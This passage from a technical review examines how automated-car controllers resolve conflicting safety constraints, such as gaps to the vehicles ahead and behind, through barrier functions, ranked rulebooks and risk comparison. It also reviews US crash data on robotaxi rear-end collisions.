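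*Graceful Vehicle Collision Avoidance using a Second-Order Nonlinear Barrier Constraint* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy) shows that a standard barrier function can fail to prevent a collision. In the paper's example, an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s when another car cuts in 10 m ahead at 10 m/s. The required gap is 2 m plus 2 seconds of travel, or 62 m, so the margin h is −52 m. With a γ of 0.5 per second, the barrier condition requires h to recover at first by half its shortfall per second. The shortfall shrinks as the theory predicts, but the cars still collide. Solving the paper's equations gives a collision after about 0.8 seconds, at a closing speed of roughly 6 m/s.

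Because h combines the gap and the speed, slowing down raises h even while the gap is still closing. A rising h therefore does not mean that a collision is becoming less likely.

The "graceful" controller uses the ratio of the actual gap to the required gap. A ratio of 1 means the gap is just long enough, and 0 means a collision. Near 1, the controller restores the gap gently, but the braking it requires grows without limit as the ratio approaches 0. In the same example, the car slowed in time to avoid hitting the one in front.

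But neither simulation limited how hard the car could brake. To avoid the collision at constant braking, the car would need 20 m/s², about twice what good tyres allow. The standard controller starts at 23 m/s², and the published formula gives a starting value of about 560 m/s² for the graceful one. If braking were limited to 10 m/s², both controllers would brake at that limit from the start and still hit the other car at a closing speed of about 14 m/s. The example shows a flaw in the standard mathematics, but no controller could have prevented that collision with real brakes.

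A second version of the graceful controller does include a braking limit, with slack on the gap constraint if the two conflict. Moon and colleagues tested it in two scenarios, with an automated car at 26.8 m/s and another car cutting in 15 m ahead at 17 m/s. The automated car avoided a collision in both, braking at its limit for about 4 seconds in one of them. But if the other car holds its speed, sustained braking of just over 3 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. A standard controller with the same required gap and a γ of 0.5 would also have braked at the limit, and with brakes of 8 m/s² it would have had about 9 m to spare. The test therefore shows that the new controller works within realistic limits, but not that it does better than the standard one. Moon and colleagues leave the proof of their collision guarantee to a later paper.

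There is no car behind in either example, so neither shows what the hard braking would do to a following driver.

### Cruise control that takes its time

Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek argue in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control* against braking as hard as possible after every cut-in, partly because doing so endangers following vehicles. Their cruise control plans the smoothest braking that will restore a safe gap within a set time. If the limit on jerk (how suddenly the braking changes) makes this impossible, the controller drops that limit. It goes straight to full braking only if a collision has become inevitable, to reduce the impact.

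The plan assumes that the car cutting in will brake at no more than 2 m/s². If it brakes harder, the recovery may take longer than the set time, and the guarantee no longer holds. To gain time, the controller tries to detect cut-ins early. It treats a neighbouring car as already in the way once that car has been more than 0.4 m off the centre of its lane and angled by more than about 2 degrees for half a second.

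When nobody cuts in, the assumptions are much stricter. The controller keeps enough distance to stop even if the car ahead brakes at 10.5 m/s², slightly harder than the automated car can. Before each step, it checks that an emergency stop would still be possible afterwards. If it cannot confirm this in time, it begins the emergency stop it checked in the previous step. The car therefore always has an emergency stop already checked against the traffic ahead.

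The extra caution need not make the ride unpleasant. Althoff and colleagues had 31 people try their controller and an existing one in a driving simulator. After an aggressive cut-in, participants rated their feeling of safety at an average of 3.68 out of 5 with the new controller and 3.06 with the old one. When a faster car merged smoothly, they rated comfort at 4.68 with the new controller and 2.19 with the old one. Most of the difference in comfort probably comes from the old controller slowing down for a car that was pulling away, since it made no allowance for cut-ins. Participants also rated the new controller's following distance as close to appropriate in both scenarios. The ratings come only from people inside the automated car, and the study did not measure whether the gentler braking helped anyone behind.

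### What the car cannot prevent alone

Prevention works best when the automated car controls most of what could go wrong. It can brake early enough to stay within its limits, steer early around an obstacle it has identified, and approach a slower car at a speed that leaves it room to slow down. Even then, a guarantee holds only if its assumptions about other drivers are true. Assuming the worst of everyone limits the car's progress, as in the lane swap, while assuming less fails to cover some real behaviour, such as a driver who cuts in and then brakes hard. How much the car's design may assume about other drivers is partly a legal question.

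The driver behind is the hardest to plan for. Worst-case analysis gives no useful answer in a single lane because it counts every starting gap as unsafe. The car in front could stop, and the car behind could keep driving until it hit the automated car. Leung and colleagues avoid this in their two-car experiments by giving both cars the same top speed and similar controls. The automated car can then always get away if it starts far enough ahead, but it could not do so behind a slower car.

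The automated car can keep extra room ahead while someone is following closely. Suppose it has 10 m more than it needs, and the follower is approaching 3 m/s faster than the rest of the traffic. By speeding up to match the follower, the automated car can hold the rear gap steady for a little over 3 seconds before the extra room runs out. That may be long enough for a distracted driver to look up. If another car moves into the extra room first, or the driver keeps looking at their phone, the controller must again choose which gap to give up.

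## If a constraint must be broken, can the order be fixed in advance?

Ranked constraints have a fixed order of importance. The controller first minimizes the violation of the top constraint. Among the actions that achieve this, it keeps those that violate the second constraint least, and so on down the list. If some action satisfies every constraint, the order makes no difference.

Many of the filters described so far already use a short ranking. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (Arnström and Garofalo, 2025) points out that hard and soft constraints are a ranking with two levels. Yu and colleagues, for example, rank the automated car's own gap first by making the gap ahead a hard constraint and the gaps behind soft ones. A longer ranking lets a designer set the order in which soft constraints should give way.

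### Ranks and weights can choose differently

Suppose that the car ahead stops suddenly and the automated car has three possible manoeuvres, with these invented scores:

| Manoeuvre | Collision risk | Missing from following drivers' gaps | Distance over the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in lane | 1.2% | 2 m | 0 m |
| Brake gently in lane | 2.0% | 0 m | 0 m |
| Brake and move partly into the next lane | 1.0% | 6 m | 1 m |

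A ranking in the order of the columns picks the third manoeuvre, because it has the lowest collision risk. A weighted sum with 10 points for each percentage point of risk and 1 point for each metre gives totals of 14, 20 and 17, so it picks hard braking.

A heavier weight on collision risk would make the two methods agree. With a weight below 2.5 points, the weighted sum picks gentle braking. Between 2.5 and 25 it picks hard braking, and above 25 it picks the same manoeuvre as the ranking. But the threshold of 25 applies only to this scene. If the risks of the first and third manoeuvres differed by 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.2, the weight would have to exceed 250.

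The ranking requires no such number, but its result is not obviously better. It reduces the room left for the drivers behind by a further 4 m and puts the car 1 m into the next lane to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points. It would do the same for a reduction of 0.002 points, far less than the likely error in any estimate of collision risk.

### Rulebooks

Ranking every pair of rules is demanding. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a scheme that doesn't require this, which they used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule is a formula that scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule. A rulebook is a set of these rules in which one rule can rank above another, two can rank equally, or two can have no order. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation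 under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as a pair that might have no order.

One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less. The scheme has no concept of infeasibility, so the car has to pick the least terrible outcome even if all of them are terrible.

In one of their examples, an obstacle partly blocks the road. The car can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer route. Both crossings leave more room around the obstacle than squeezing past does. Getting past the obstacle ranks first and path length ranks last. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle rank in between, with no order between those two. All three paths around the obstacle therefore rank above stopping, and the shorter crossing ranks above the longer one. But the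 rulebook does not rank squeezing past against crossing the boundary. The car squeezes past if a developer later ranks lane keeping above clearance, and crosses if clearance ranks higher.

Censi and colleagues prove that a developer can rank two rules that had no order between them, merge rules of equal rank into one, or add a new rule below all the others without reversing any strict preference already in the rulebook. This would let a regulator fix some priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public debate. The priorities left to manufacturers could still matter to people on the road, since in this example they determine how close the car passes to the obstacle.

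### A parked car and two pedestrians

In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a controller. They sort the rules into ranked groups, and rules in the same group have equal rank. The controller first uses barrier functions to look for a path that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group and tries again, moving up the ranking until it finds a path.

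Their case study ranks eight rules. Keeping clear of pedestrians is in the top group, lane keeping and a smooth ride share the second-lowest rank, and keeping to a minimum speed is alone at the bottom.

In one scene, the automated car approaches a parked vehicle that a pedestrian has just got out of, with a second pedestrian and a moving vehicle nearby. No path satisfies all eight rules, so the controller relaxes the minimum speed rule. The car then stops before reaching the parked vehicle and satisfies the other seven rules, which makes stopping the best outcome under the ranking.

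Xiao and colleagues thought stopping might not be desirable, so they also relaxed the constraints on lane keeping and ride smoothness. The car then drove round the parked vehicle. It scored 0.058 for breaking lane keeping and 0.359 for breaking the minimum speed, on scales where zero means no violation, and its ride was still smooth enough. Under their ranking, this is worse than stopping because lane keeping ranks above the minimum speed. They had in effect overruled the ranking after seeing what it produced. Moving the minimum speed above lane keeping would fix this case, but the car might then also leave its lane whenever it was stuck behind slow traffic.

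They also used the ranking to pass or fail hand-drawn paths. In the same scene, one path broke lane keeping by 0.025 and the clearance from moving vehicles by 0.01. It failed because the controller found an alternative that kept the full clearance, although this broke lane keeping by 0.028 and the minimum speed by 0.742. By the formula for the clearance rule, a score of 0.01 means a typical shortfall of about 2% of the largest clearance the rule can require. The ranking counted that shortfall as worse than driving far below the minimum speed for much of the manoeuvre.

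Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that failing a path for being only slightly worse could lead to far too many failures. They suggest a "provisional pass" that prompts a closer look. That would work for reviewing recorded drives, but a moving car has to choose a path.

### Tolerances and groups

Halder and colleagues offer a remedy that works while the car is driving. They write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold and when, such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually get past the obstacle". Rules written this way can also be scored by how far a path satisfies or breaks them.

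They illustrate the problem with two paths. The first breaks the top rule by 3.005 and the second rule by 100, while the other breaks them by 3.006 and 2. A strict ranking selects the first path, which reduces the violation of the top rule by 0.001 but increases the violation of the second by 98. To avoid this, they divide each score into bands and compare the bands. In the table above, the first and third manoeuvres would tie on collision risk if one band ran from 0.5% to 1.5%. The ranking would then compare the missing gaps and select hard braking.

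Bands make it possible to write the ranking as a weighted sum after all. In one of their examples, the rule against collisions has a score of 0 or 1, progress has a score from 0 to 6, and lane keeping has a score from 0 to 3. Weights of 32, 4 and 1 reproduce the ranking exactly. Moving progress by one band changes the sum by 4 points, while lane keeping can change it by at most 3. For scores that can take any value, no such weights exist in general.

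A small difference can still matter if it crosses the edge of a band, however. With an edge at 1.1%, the same difference of 0.2 percentage points would again decide the outcome, and the car would move into the next lane. A designer who wants the car to ignore trivial differences has to choose where differences start to count, which requires a judgement much like the one needed to set a weight.

Halder and colleagues tested the bands on 10,000 random problems with eight rules each. They measured how much more a banded ranking broke the rules than a strict ranking did, and found that finer bands reduced the difference. This shows that bands can closely imitate a strict ranking, but not that they make better compromises, because finer bands also bring back more of the original problem. In one of their examples with coarse bands, the solution broke the second rule more than necessary but satisfied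 the third, which the strict solution could not. Their test counts the extra violation of the second rule as an error, but a designer may want that kind of compromise.

The other common answer is to rank groups of rules in a strict order and let rules within the same group trade off against each other. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, uses groups such as safety-critical rules, road-structure rules and passenger-comfort rules. It treats its group orders only as baselines, because different situations call for different orders. The designer then has to fix in advance a set of rankings and a way of recognising which one applies, and a car that misjudges the situation would use the wrong ranking.

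### Solving a ranking quickly enough

Following a ranking can require a separate optimisation for each level, and each one must preserve the results from the levels above. Halder and colleagues compared this stepwise method with their single weighted sum in 1,750 recorded and simulated traffic scenes from CommonRoad, a public benchmark. Their planner had 12 ranked rules, from the car's physical limits and avoiding collisions down to comfort and keeping to a schedule.

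The stepwise method took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenes. The single sum took 0.38 seconds, and the two methods gave nearly identical results where both succeeded. Even where the stepwise method failed, a solution exists in principle, because the path from one step always satisfies the requirements of the next. But both methods search by trying random paths, and the stepwise one discards every path that disturbs a higher rule, so it may have none left.

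Even 0.38 seconds is slow for a car in an emergency. The planner is meant to replan after each 0.2-second step, so it would fall behind on the workstation Halder and colleagues used.

Arnström and Garofalo get much faster results for a simpler class of problem, in which every constraint is linear. They simulated a car that moved at constant speed and could only steer, with six levels of constraints. The first three were, in order, the mechanical limit on steering, a limit on tyre slip and staying on the road. The last three were each to avoid one obstacle, and the car could not avoid all three. Their solver resolved the conflicts and computed the steering within the controller's 10-millisecond cycle for all three orders of the obstacles they tried, and the car's path changed with the order. Problems with more conflicts took longer. The plan covered only 0.3 seconds of driving, and a simulation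 without braking is a poor guide to the two-gap conflict. However, a few constraints on a single acceleration would be a much smaller problem for the same solver.

In Arnström and Garofalo's introductory example, a car ranks avoiding collisions above staying on the road. In their experiment, staying on the road ranks above avoiding each of the three obstacles. Either order can make sense, depending on whether the obstacle is a cardboard box or a child and on what lies beside the road. A ranking with only one category for obstacles doesn't distinguish between these cases.

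### Measuring a violation by depth, duration or both

Even when a rule and its rank are fixed, the choice of manoeuvre can depend on how a violation is measured. Suppose one manoeuvre puts the car 5 m inside the safe gap to the driver behind for 1 second, and another puts it 2 m inside for 4 seconds. The second is better if violations are measured by the worst shortfall. The first is better if they are measured by duration, or by shortfall multiplied by duration (5 metre-seconds against 8).

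Measuring a gap violation by duration alone is dangerous, because once the gap is too short, shortening it further adds no penalty. Censi and colleagues discuss the same problem using the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If a rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has broken the limit does not improve its score by slowing down again. Scoring the time spent above the limit rewards slowing down sooner, and multiplying that time by the largest excess also penalizes speeding by a lot.

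Depth alone has the opposite weakness. If only the worst moment counts, a car that is 1 m outside its lane can stay there with no further penalty. Halder and colleagues compared several measures in a scene where an automated car must move over for an ambulance approaching from behind. With a measure based only on duration, the car drove off the road and did not return, whereas with one that combines depth and duration, it moved over quickly and came back soon afterwards.

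Halder and colleagues' combined measure adds the two, with a weight on duration. At the setting they used in the traffic scenes, another 0.2 seconds outside the lane counts about as much as another metre outside it. Ranking the rules removes the need for weights between them, but a weight inside each rule can still determine what the car does. They consider this weight easy to set, because the designer considers only one rule at a time.

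The choice of measure matters most for collisions. In the same planner, the rule against collisions is either satisfied or broken. If every path leads to a collision, an impact at 50 km/h counts the same as one at 5 km/h, and the planner chooses between them using lower-ranked rules about distances, lanes and speed limits. Halder and colleagues note that other settings are possible. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision by the kinetic energy it transfers to people's bodies, so that the car would still brake as hard as it could before an unavoidable impact.

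### Two people protected by rules of the same rank

Most of these rankings order types of rules. Keeping a safe gap is one type, whether the gap protects the driver ahead or the driver behind. In the earlier worked example, no acceleration satisfied the constraints on both gaps. If the two gaps have equal rank, the ranking alone doesn't determine what the car should do.

Under Censi and colleagues' definition of a rulebook, equal rank alone does not balance one rule against another, although *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes a weighted sum as a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank. An action that is better for the driver ahead and worse for the driver behind cannot be compared with one that does the reverse. To balance the two rules, somebody first has to merge them into one score. As with the penalties in a filter, adding the squared shortfalls splits the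 shortage evenly, while adding the plain shortfalls produces a tie, which the next lower-ranked rule decides.

Xiao and colleagues combine violations against several pedestrians by averaging the squares and taking the square root. Suppose a car has two possible paths past two pedestrians. The first leaves one pedestrian 60% short of the required clearance and the other with plenty of room, while the second leaves both 40% short. Under their formula, the first path scores 0.42 and the second 0.40, so the second is the smaller violation. Under a plain average, the scores are 0.30 and 0.40, so the first is smaller. The choice of average therefore determines whether one person should bear a larger danger so that another can be safe.

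A designer can avoid ties by splitting a rule according to whom it protects or who caused the danger. Censi and colleagues split the rule against collisions in two, giving priority to avoiding collisions that would be the automated car's fault over avoiding those caused by somebody else. If the car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming car in the opposite lane, it hits the object. They also tested the split with vehicles approaching at 1 m/s and a collision unavoidable, and the planned path changed when the two kinds of collision were ranked differently instead of equally. But a designer who splits a rule this way must decide who ought to come first, which is an ethical and legal question rather than a technical one.

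Leaving a road user out of the ranking also sets a priority. Halder and colleagues' fifth rule requires a safe distance to the car ahead, except for about 2 seconds after another car cuts in. A car behind is covered only by the rule against collisions and a fixed minimum distance. In Xiao and colleagues' case study, the clearance rule for moving vehicles covers the front, left and right of the automated car but not the back. If either planner braked hard in front of a distracted driver, Halder and colleagues' ranking would not count the shrinking safe gap behind as a violation until the cars were very close, and Xiao and colleagues' ranking would not count it even then.

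### Comparing consequences instead

A fixed ranking cannot adapt to the situation. This is the main objection to it in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026; STL is signal temporal logic). Wu and Lyu divide the rules into those the car may never break, such as staying on the drivable surface, and those that are negotiable. When the rules conflict, the controller first finds the smallest total amount by which the negotiable rules must be relaxed. It then allows somewhat more than that minimum and compares the actions by the risk each imposes on the people nearby.

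The risk to each road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity and by how vulnerable that person is. The controller discards any action if another would lower the risk to at least one person without raising it for anyone else. The remaining actions form the Pareto front, where switching to an action that lowers one person's risk raises someone else's.

Wu and Lyu minimise one person's risk while capping the other's, and repeat this with different caps. This can find compromises that both rankings and weighted sums miss. Suppose that three actions impose risks of 0 and 10, 10 and 0, or 6 and 6 on two people. Ranking one person's risk above the other's selects one of the first two actions. So does every weighted sum, because equal weights give the even split a total of 12 against 10 for the others, and unequal weights favour one of the other two even more. With a cap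 of 7, Wu and Lyu's method would select the even split.

Their first test resembles the two-gap conflict. The automated car is about to enter a junction with an ambulance close behind, parked cars on both sides and a pedestrian who suddenly starts to cross. It should cross the junction while keeping 2 m from both the pedestrian and the ambulance. Some actions, such as accelerating round the pedestrian or braking so abruptly that the ambulance might hit the car, would meet the first stage's requirement but carry needless risk. The chosen action was a gradual left turn with smooth braking.

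In the second test, the automated car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. Two stationary cars block the way ahead and a cyclist is coming the other way. The action that broke the rules least in total was to edge slightly into the emergency lane. When the controller compared risks instead, it accelerated and moved further into that lane to get out of the way. This looks clearly better, but it isn't evidence against ranking, because a ranking that put clearance from other people above the ban on the emergency lane would also have used as much of the lane as it needed. Minimising the total violation gave a poor answer because it treated a metre of emergency lane as equal to a metre of somebody's safety margin.

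The method also leaves open the hardest choice, which is who should bear the risk. An action that is best for the ambulance crew and terrible for the pedestrian stays on the Pareto front, because no other action is better for everyone. Wu and Lyu allow up to 4 m more violation than the minimum, which is enough to give up both 2 m clearances completely. They then select the action on the front that is closest to what an ordinary controller would have done, so who bears the risk depends partly on that controller's behaviour. As long as each person's risk is compared separately, the pedestrian's greater vulnerability does not affect which actions stay on the front, because it multiplies the pedestrian's risk from every action by the same number.

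Adding the risks together would make vulnerability count, but it would also bring back weights, and the severity formula would produce strange ones. Severity depends on the masses of both parties, and the test assumes 70 kg for the pedestrian and 5,000 kg for the ambulance. With severity on a common scale, a collision with the ambulance would count almost six times as much as one with the pedestrian at the same probability and impact speed.

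Wu and Lyu present these two scenes as plots of the car's path and controls, without success rates over many runs, and they list faster calculation as future work. A designer could use their comparison to see beforehand which drivers or pedestrians would bear more risk under each option. In an emergency, though, nobody has time to compare the options, so the car still needs a rule for choosing one.

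## What does the record on public roads show?

If automated cars often protected the gap ahead at the expense of the driver behind, they would hit the car in front less often and be hit from behind more often. US crash data fit the first prediction but, at least for Waymo, not the second. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage for a comparison.

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving their automated cars. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), uses these reports to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, supported the study. Waymo took no part in it, but the mileage figures come from Waymo, and the operators wrote the crash descriptions.

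### Rear-end crashes per mile

The regulator's files for July 2021 to December 2024 held 977 separate incidents. Teoh and colleagues removed those that happened off public roads, happened under manual driving or involved no real crash, which left 736. Many were trivial, because companies had to report almost any contact, whereas human drivers seldom call the police about a scratched bumper. The three researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

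Those Waymo cars had covered about 50 million miles. The benchmark was police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving, and both figures excluded motorways.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car hit it from behind (two cars) | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
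| It hit the car ahead (two cars) | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

At the human rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 22 crashes in each of the first two rows. Both counts are lower, so the totals give no sign that keeping a safer gap ahead put drivers behind at greater risk. The interval in the first row just includes 1, so 13 crashes are too few to rule out a rate equal to that of human drivers, but they make a large increase unlikely.

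In the same data, two-car crashes in which another driver hit the car from behind make up 20% of Waymo's crashes but only 11% of human drivers'. Waymo's share is higher because its other crashes fell even more, although the percentages alone can suggest that more drivers ran into its cars.

The count of 13 could have been higher or lower. Teoh and colleagues included the "maybe" cases to avoid flattering Waymo. Across all operators, 24 rear-end crashes were "maybe" and 29 were "yes", so a stricter standard could have reduced the count considerably.

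Empty cars may have biased the count in the other direction. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) analysed 2,273 ordinary rear-end crashes from one state's records and found that injuries were more common in the car in front. But 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. The researchers considered injury, among other factors, when judging whether a crash was reportable, so they may have left out some impacts that would have counted if the Waymo car had been carrying passengers.

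The roads also differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Slow city streets have more stops and queues, where rear-end crashes are easy to cause, but the impacts tend to be milder. Without mileage for each type of road, it is hard to know how much this affected the comparison.

By March 2026, Waymo's driverless mileage had grown to about 220 million miles in five areas, and it reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That figure covers all types of crash, regardless of fault, so a large fall in crashes at junctions could hide a rise in rear-end crashes. If other drivers still hit Waymo cars from behind at the earlier rate, 220 million miles would produce about 57 such crashes, and the confidence interval would narrow to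 roughly 0.46–0.78. Repeating the comparison on this mileage could therefore show whether the rate is lower than for human drivers.

### Who hits whom

Other operators don't publish comparable mileage, but their crash reports show which car hit which. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used the regulator's files to compare crashes of driverless cars from every operator with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang divided the number of times a driverless car hit the vehicle ahead by the number of times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers this ratio is 1, since every two-car rear-end crash has one car in each role. For driverless cars in 2021–2024 it was 0.121, or about one to eight, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The count covered crashes with a towed vehicle, an airbag deployment or at least a minor injury.

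Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless incidents in Jang's main comparison. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45, so there is much less evidence about the other operators. Teoh and colleagues' counts of 2 and 13 give a similar ratio of 0.15. This is only weak confirmation, because both studies draw on the same reports.

A low ratio can mean that automated cars rarely hit anyone, that drivers often hit them, or both. Jang points out that abrupt braking could lower the ratio by causing more crashes from behind. If braking had doubled those crashes, the ratio without it would have been about 0.24, still far below 1. Braking could explain the whole difference only if it had multiplied them by eight. The mileage comparison rules that out for Waymo.

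Jang looked for this effect by checking whether the automated cars were stationary at the time of the crash. In rear-end crashes, 52% of them were, compared with 65% of human-driven cars. In several other types of crash, automated cars were stationary far more often than human-driven ones. For example, they were stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Because rear-end crashes did not follow this pattern, Jang concludes that the data do not show abrupt braking distorting the ratio.

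That test seems weak, however, because a driver following closely may hit a hard-braking car while it is still slowing down, and the crash would then count as one with a moving car. More abrupt braking could therefore reduce the share of struck cars that were stationary. The lower figure for automated cars is consistent with this but doesn't show that it happened, since a moving car might also have been accelerating or driving steadily.

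The way companies describe their crashes is another source of error. Jang used a language model to sort the written descriptions, and told it to ignore fault and consider only which part of each car made contact. In the regulator's separate record of contact areas, the automated car hit the other car in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to how the operators framed events, and based the ratio on the contact records instead. Teoh and colleagues took the cars' roles from the written descriptions. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, or all three discussed it, but this would not correct a description that left something out.

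Older crash reports show a similar pattern. Jang cites a 2017 analysis by Favarò and colleagues of crash reports that companies testing automated cars filed in California between 2014 and 2017. In most of these crashes, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, usually while that car was stopped or nearly stopped. Without a mileage comparison, this pattern cannot show whether the automated cars' behaviour made such crashes more common per mile.

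### When the car in front may have contributed

Teoh and colleagues also judged whether the automated car was the main contributor to each crash. This is more relevant to conflicting constraints, because a car can cause a rear-end crash without hitting anyone itself. Across all operators, including those with a human supervisor on board, there were 53 reportable rear-end crashes. The automated car hit the vehicle ahead in 3 of them, and the researchers considered it the main contributor, or possibly so, in 7. So in at least 4 crashes, they thought the automated car might have been mainly responsible even though another vehicle had run into it or into a third car.

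An unnecessary stop could explain such a crash, but so could a lane change into a short gap, and the published totals don't separate the two. They also don't separate out the crashes in which the automated car had a good reason to brake. Braking for a pedestrian could protect one person and endanger another, but if the driver behind runs into the car, the study classifies the crash as a rear-end crash and does not record that a pedestrian was involved.

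A lower overall rate could also hide some harm. An automated car that keeps a long gap ahead can often brake early and gently, which gives the driver behind more time. Suppose this had reduced Waymo's expected 22 crashes from behind to 9, but conflicts between constraints had then caused 4 more. The total of 13 would still look like an improvement on human drivers. An engineer would want to find those 4 crashes, even though the total might matter more to someone deciding whether to put the cars on the road.

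### What a crash report leaves out

Crash reports seldom include what the controller computed, so a rear-end crash doesn't prove that constraints conflicted. The car may have been waiting at a red light for 20 seconds, with every constraint satisfied, when a driver ran into it. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's car was stopped in 28 of its 64 crashes, but that count alone doesn't show how long the car had been stopped or how hard it had braked.

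Conflicts can also be missing from the crash record. In the earlier worked example, an attentive driver behind would have braked gently, and nobody would have filed a report. Since June 2025, the regulator has also applied a higher reporting threshold for property damage, which brings the data closer to police records but leaves out more of the light contacts that a brief conflict might cause.

Teoh and colleagues recommend several improvements to the reports, including monthly mileage, standard codes for damage and a record of who or what was controlling the car just before impact. These would make crash rates easier to compare. Finding a constraint conflict would take data from inside the car, covering at least the several seconds before the impact:

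- the car's estimates of the gaps and speeds ahead and behind, with their uncertainty
- the acceleration that the planner proposed and the one that the car carried out
- the limit that each constraint placed on the acceleration, and any slack the controller used
- whether the solver found a solution, and what the car did if it found none

With these records, an investigator could check directly whether the constraints conflicted and see how the controller divided the shortfall. If the car had braked for an object that wasn't there, the position estimates would help reveal that error, which better constraints would not have prevented.

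Some controllers have no constraint for the driver behind, so no conflict would appear in their logs. An investigator could still calculate how the car would have had to drive to keep a safe gap behind it, and compare that with what it did. For a learned controller, which may have no explicit constraints, the investigator could replay the moments before the crash in a simulator with and without the following car. If the controller brakes the same way both times, it made no allowance for that driver. The investigator would also need to test gentler braking in the simulator, because the automated car may have had no better option.

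Measuring how often conflicts occur would require logs from crashes and the same logs from ordinary driving, including all the times when the driver behind simply slowed down.

### Ordinary traffic can break an engineer's rule

Such logs would also contain many conflicts that put nobody in immediate danger, because engineers can set constraints stricter than the way people drive. As a small example, *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner on drone recordings of real traffic. For each pair of cars, the planner had to find a path for the second car that reached its destination while staying at least 10 m from the first. This hard constraint was the same at every speed, although 10 m amounts to 2 seconds of headway at 5 m/s and only a third of a second at 30 m/s.

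In one recording from an intersection, the human driver stayed less than 10 m behind the car ahead for an extended period, but the planner found no path through the same situation that satisfied its constraints. On a motorway, 42 of 1,018 pairs of vehicles failed a check before planning began, for reasons such as starting less than 10 m apart.

The planner also failed on about 160 of the motorway pairs, but that number is weak evidence of how closely people follow each other. Geng and colleagues did not allow the planner to overtake on the motorway, so it had no solution if the car ahead ended up beyond the second car's destination. Some pairs started just over 10 m apart, and the second car's initial speed then made it impossible to keep the minimum distance. The planner's search method also sometimes failed at intersections and roundabouts, for instance when the two cars were travelling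 in opposite directions.

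## Whose safety should give way?

Whoever sets a controller's weights, slack or ranking also decides who gets less room when there isn't enough for everyone. Engineers and ethicists have proposed several ways to make that choice, and these can lead to quite different driving.

### A stopped car ahead and a motorcyclist behind

An automated car with one passenger is travelling at 20 m/s on a motorway. The van ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car 38 m away, with its driver still inside. A motorcyclist is following 8 m behind the automated car at the same speed. The rider will take one second to react to the brake lights and will then brake at 7 m/s². Traffic fills the lanes on both sides, so the automated car can only choose how hard to brake. Ignoring the small push from the motorcycle, the results are:

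| Braking | What happens ahead | Speed at which the motorcyclist hits the automated car |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 m/s² | Hits the stopped car at 5.9 m/s | About 3 m/s, after the crash ahead |
| 5.3 m/s² | Stops 0.3 m short | 3.1 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | Stops 4.7 m short | 5.1 m/s |
| 7 m/s² | Stops 9.4 m short | 7.0 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | Stops 13 m short | 8.5 m/s |

The automated car has to brake at about 5.3 m/s² or more to avoid hitting the stopped car, but if it brakes at more than about 4.9 m/s², the motorcyclist will hit it from behind, so no level of braking avoids both collisions.

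### The automated car's own gap first

Yu and colleagues give four reasons for making only the gap ahead a hard constraint. The controller is primarily responsible for the automated car's own safety. A crash involving the automated car would also affect the cars behind. Human drivers may not behave as the model predicts. Finally, the formula that protects the cars behind works only while the automated car's gap ahead is safe.

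The appeal to responsibility fits the familiar rule that drivers must not hit the car ahead. But the automated car in this design also receives data about the drivers behind it and is built to adjust its speed to smooth theirs, which makes it harder to excuse its controller from responsibility for them.

The argument about further crashes holds up well in the motorcyclist's case. Braking at 4.8 m/s² would spare the rider only if the automated car didn't then hit the stopped car. It does, so the rider hits the automated car anyway, and two more people are in a crash. However, the argument only supports braking hard enough to avoid the crash ahead, which takes 5.3 m/s². It gives no reason to keep another 9 m free in front.

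The two gaps do differ, because driver models are unreliable and, with a minimum headway, only the follower's constraint depends on a guess about what a driver is doing. This is a good reason to distrust the exact number the constraint produces, but uncertainty about a person does not make that person's safety less important. A designer could add a margin for error, as Yu and colleagues did when they were unsure of the gaps behind.

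The last reason follows from their construction, which ties each follower's margin to the automated car's. A constraint written directly on the follower's gap would not have this weakness. The reason explains why their filter needs the gap ahead, but it does little to settle who ought to bear the danger.

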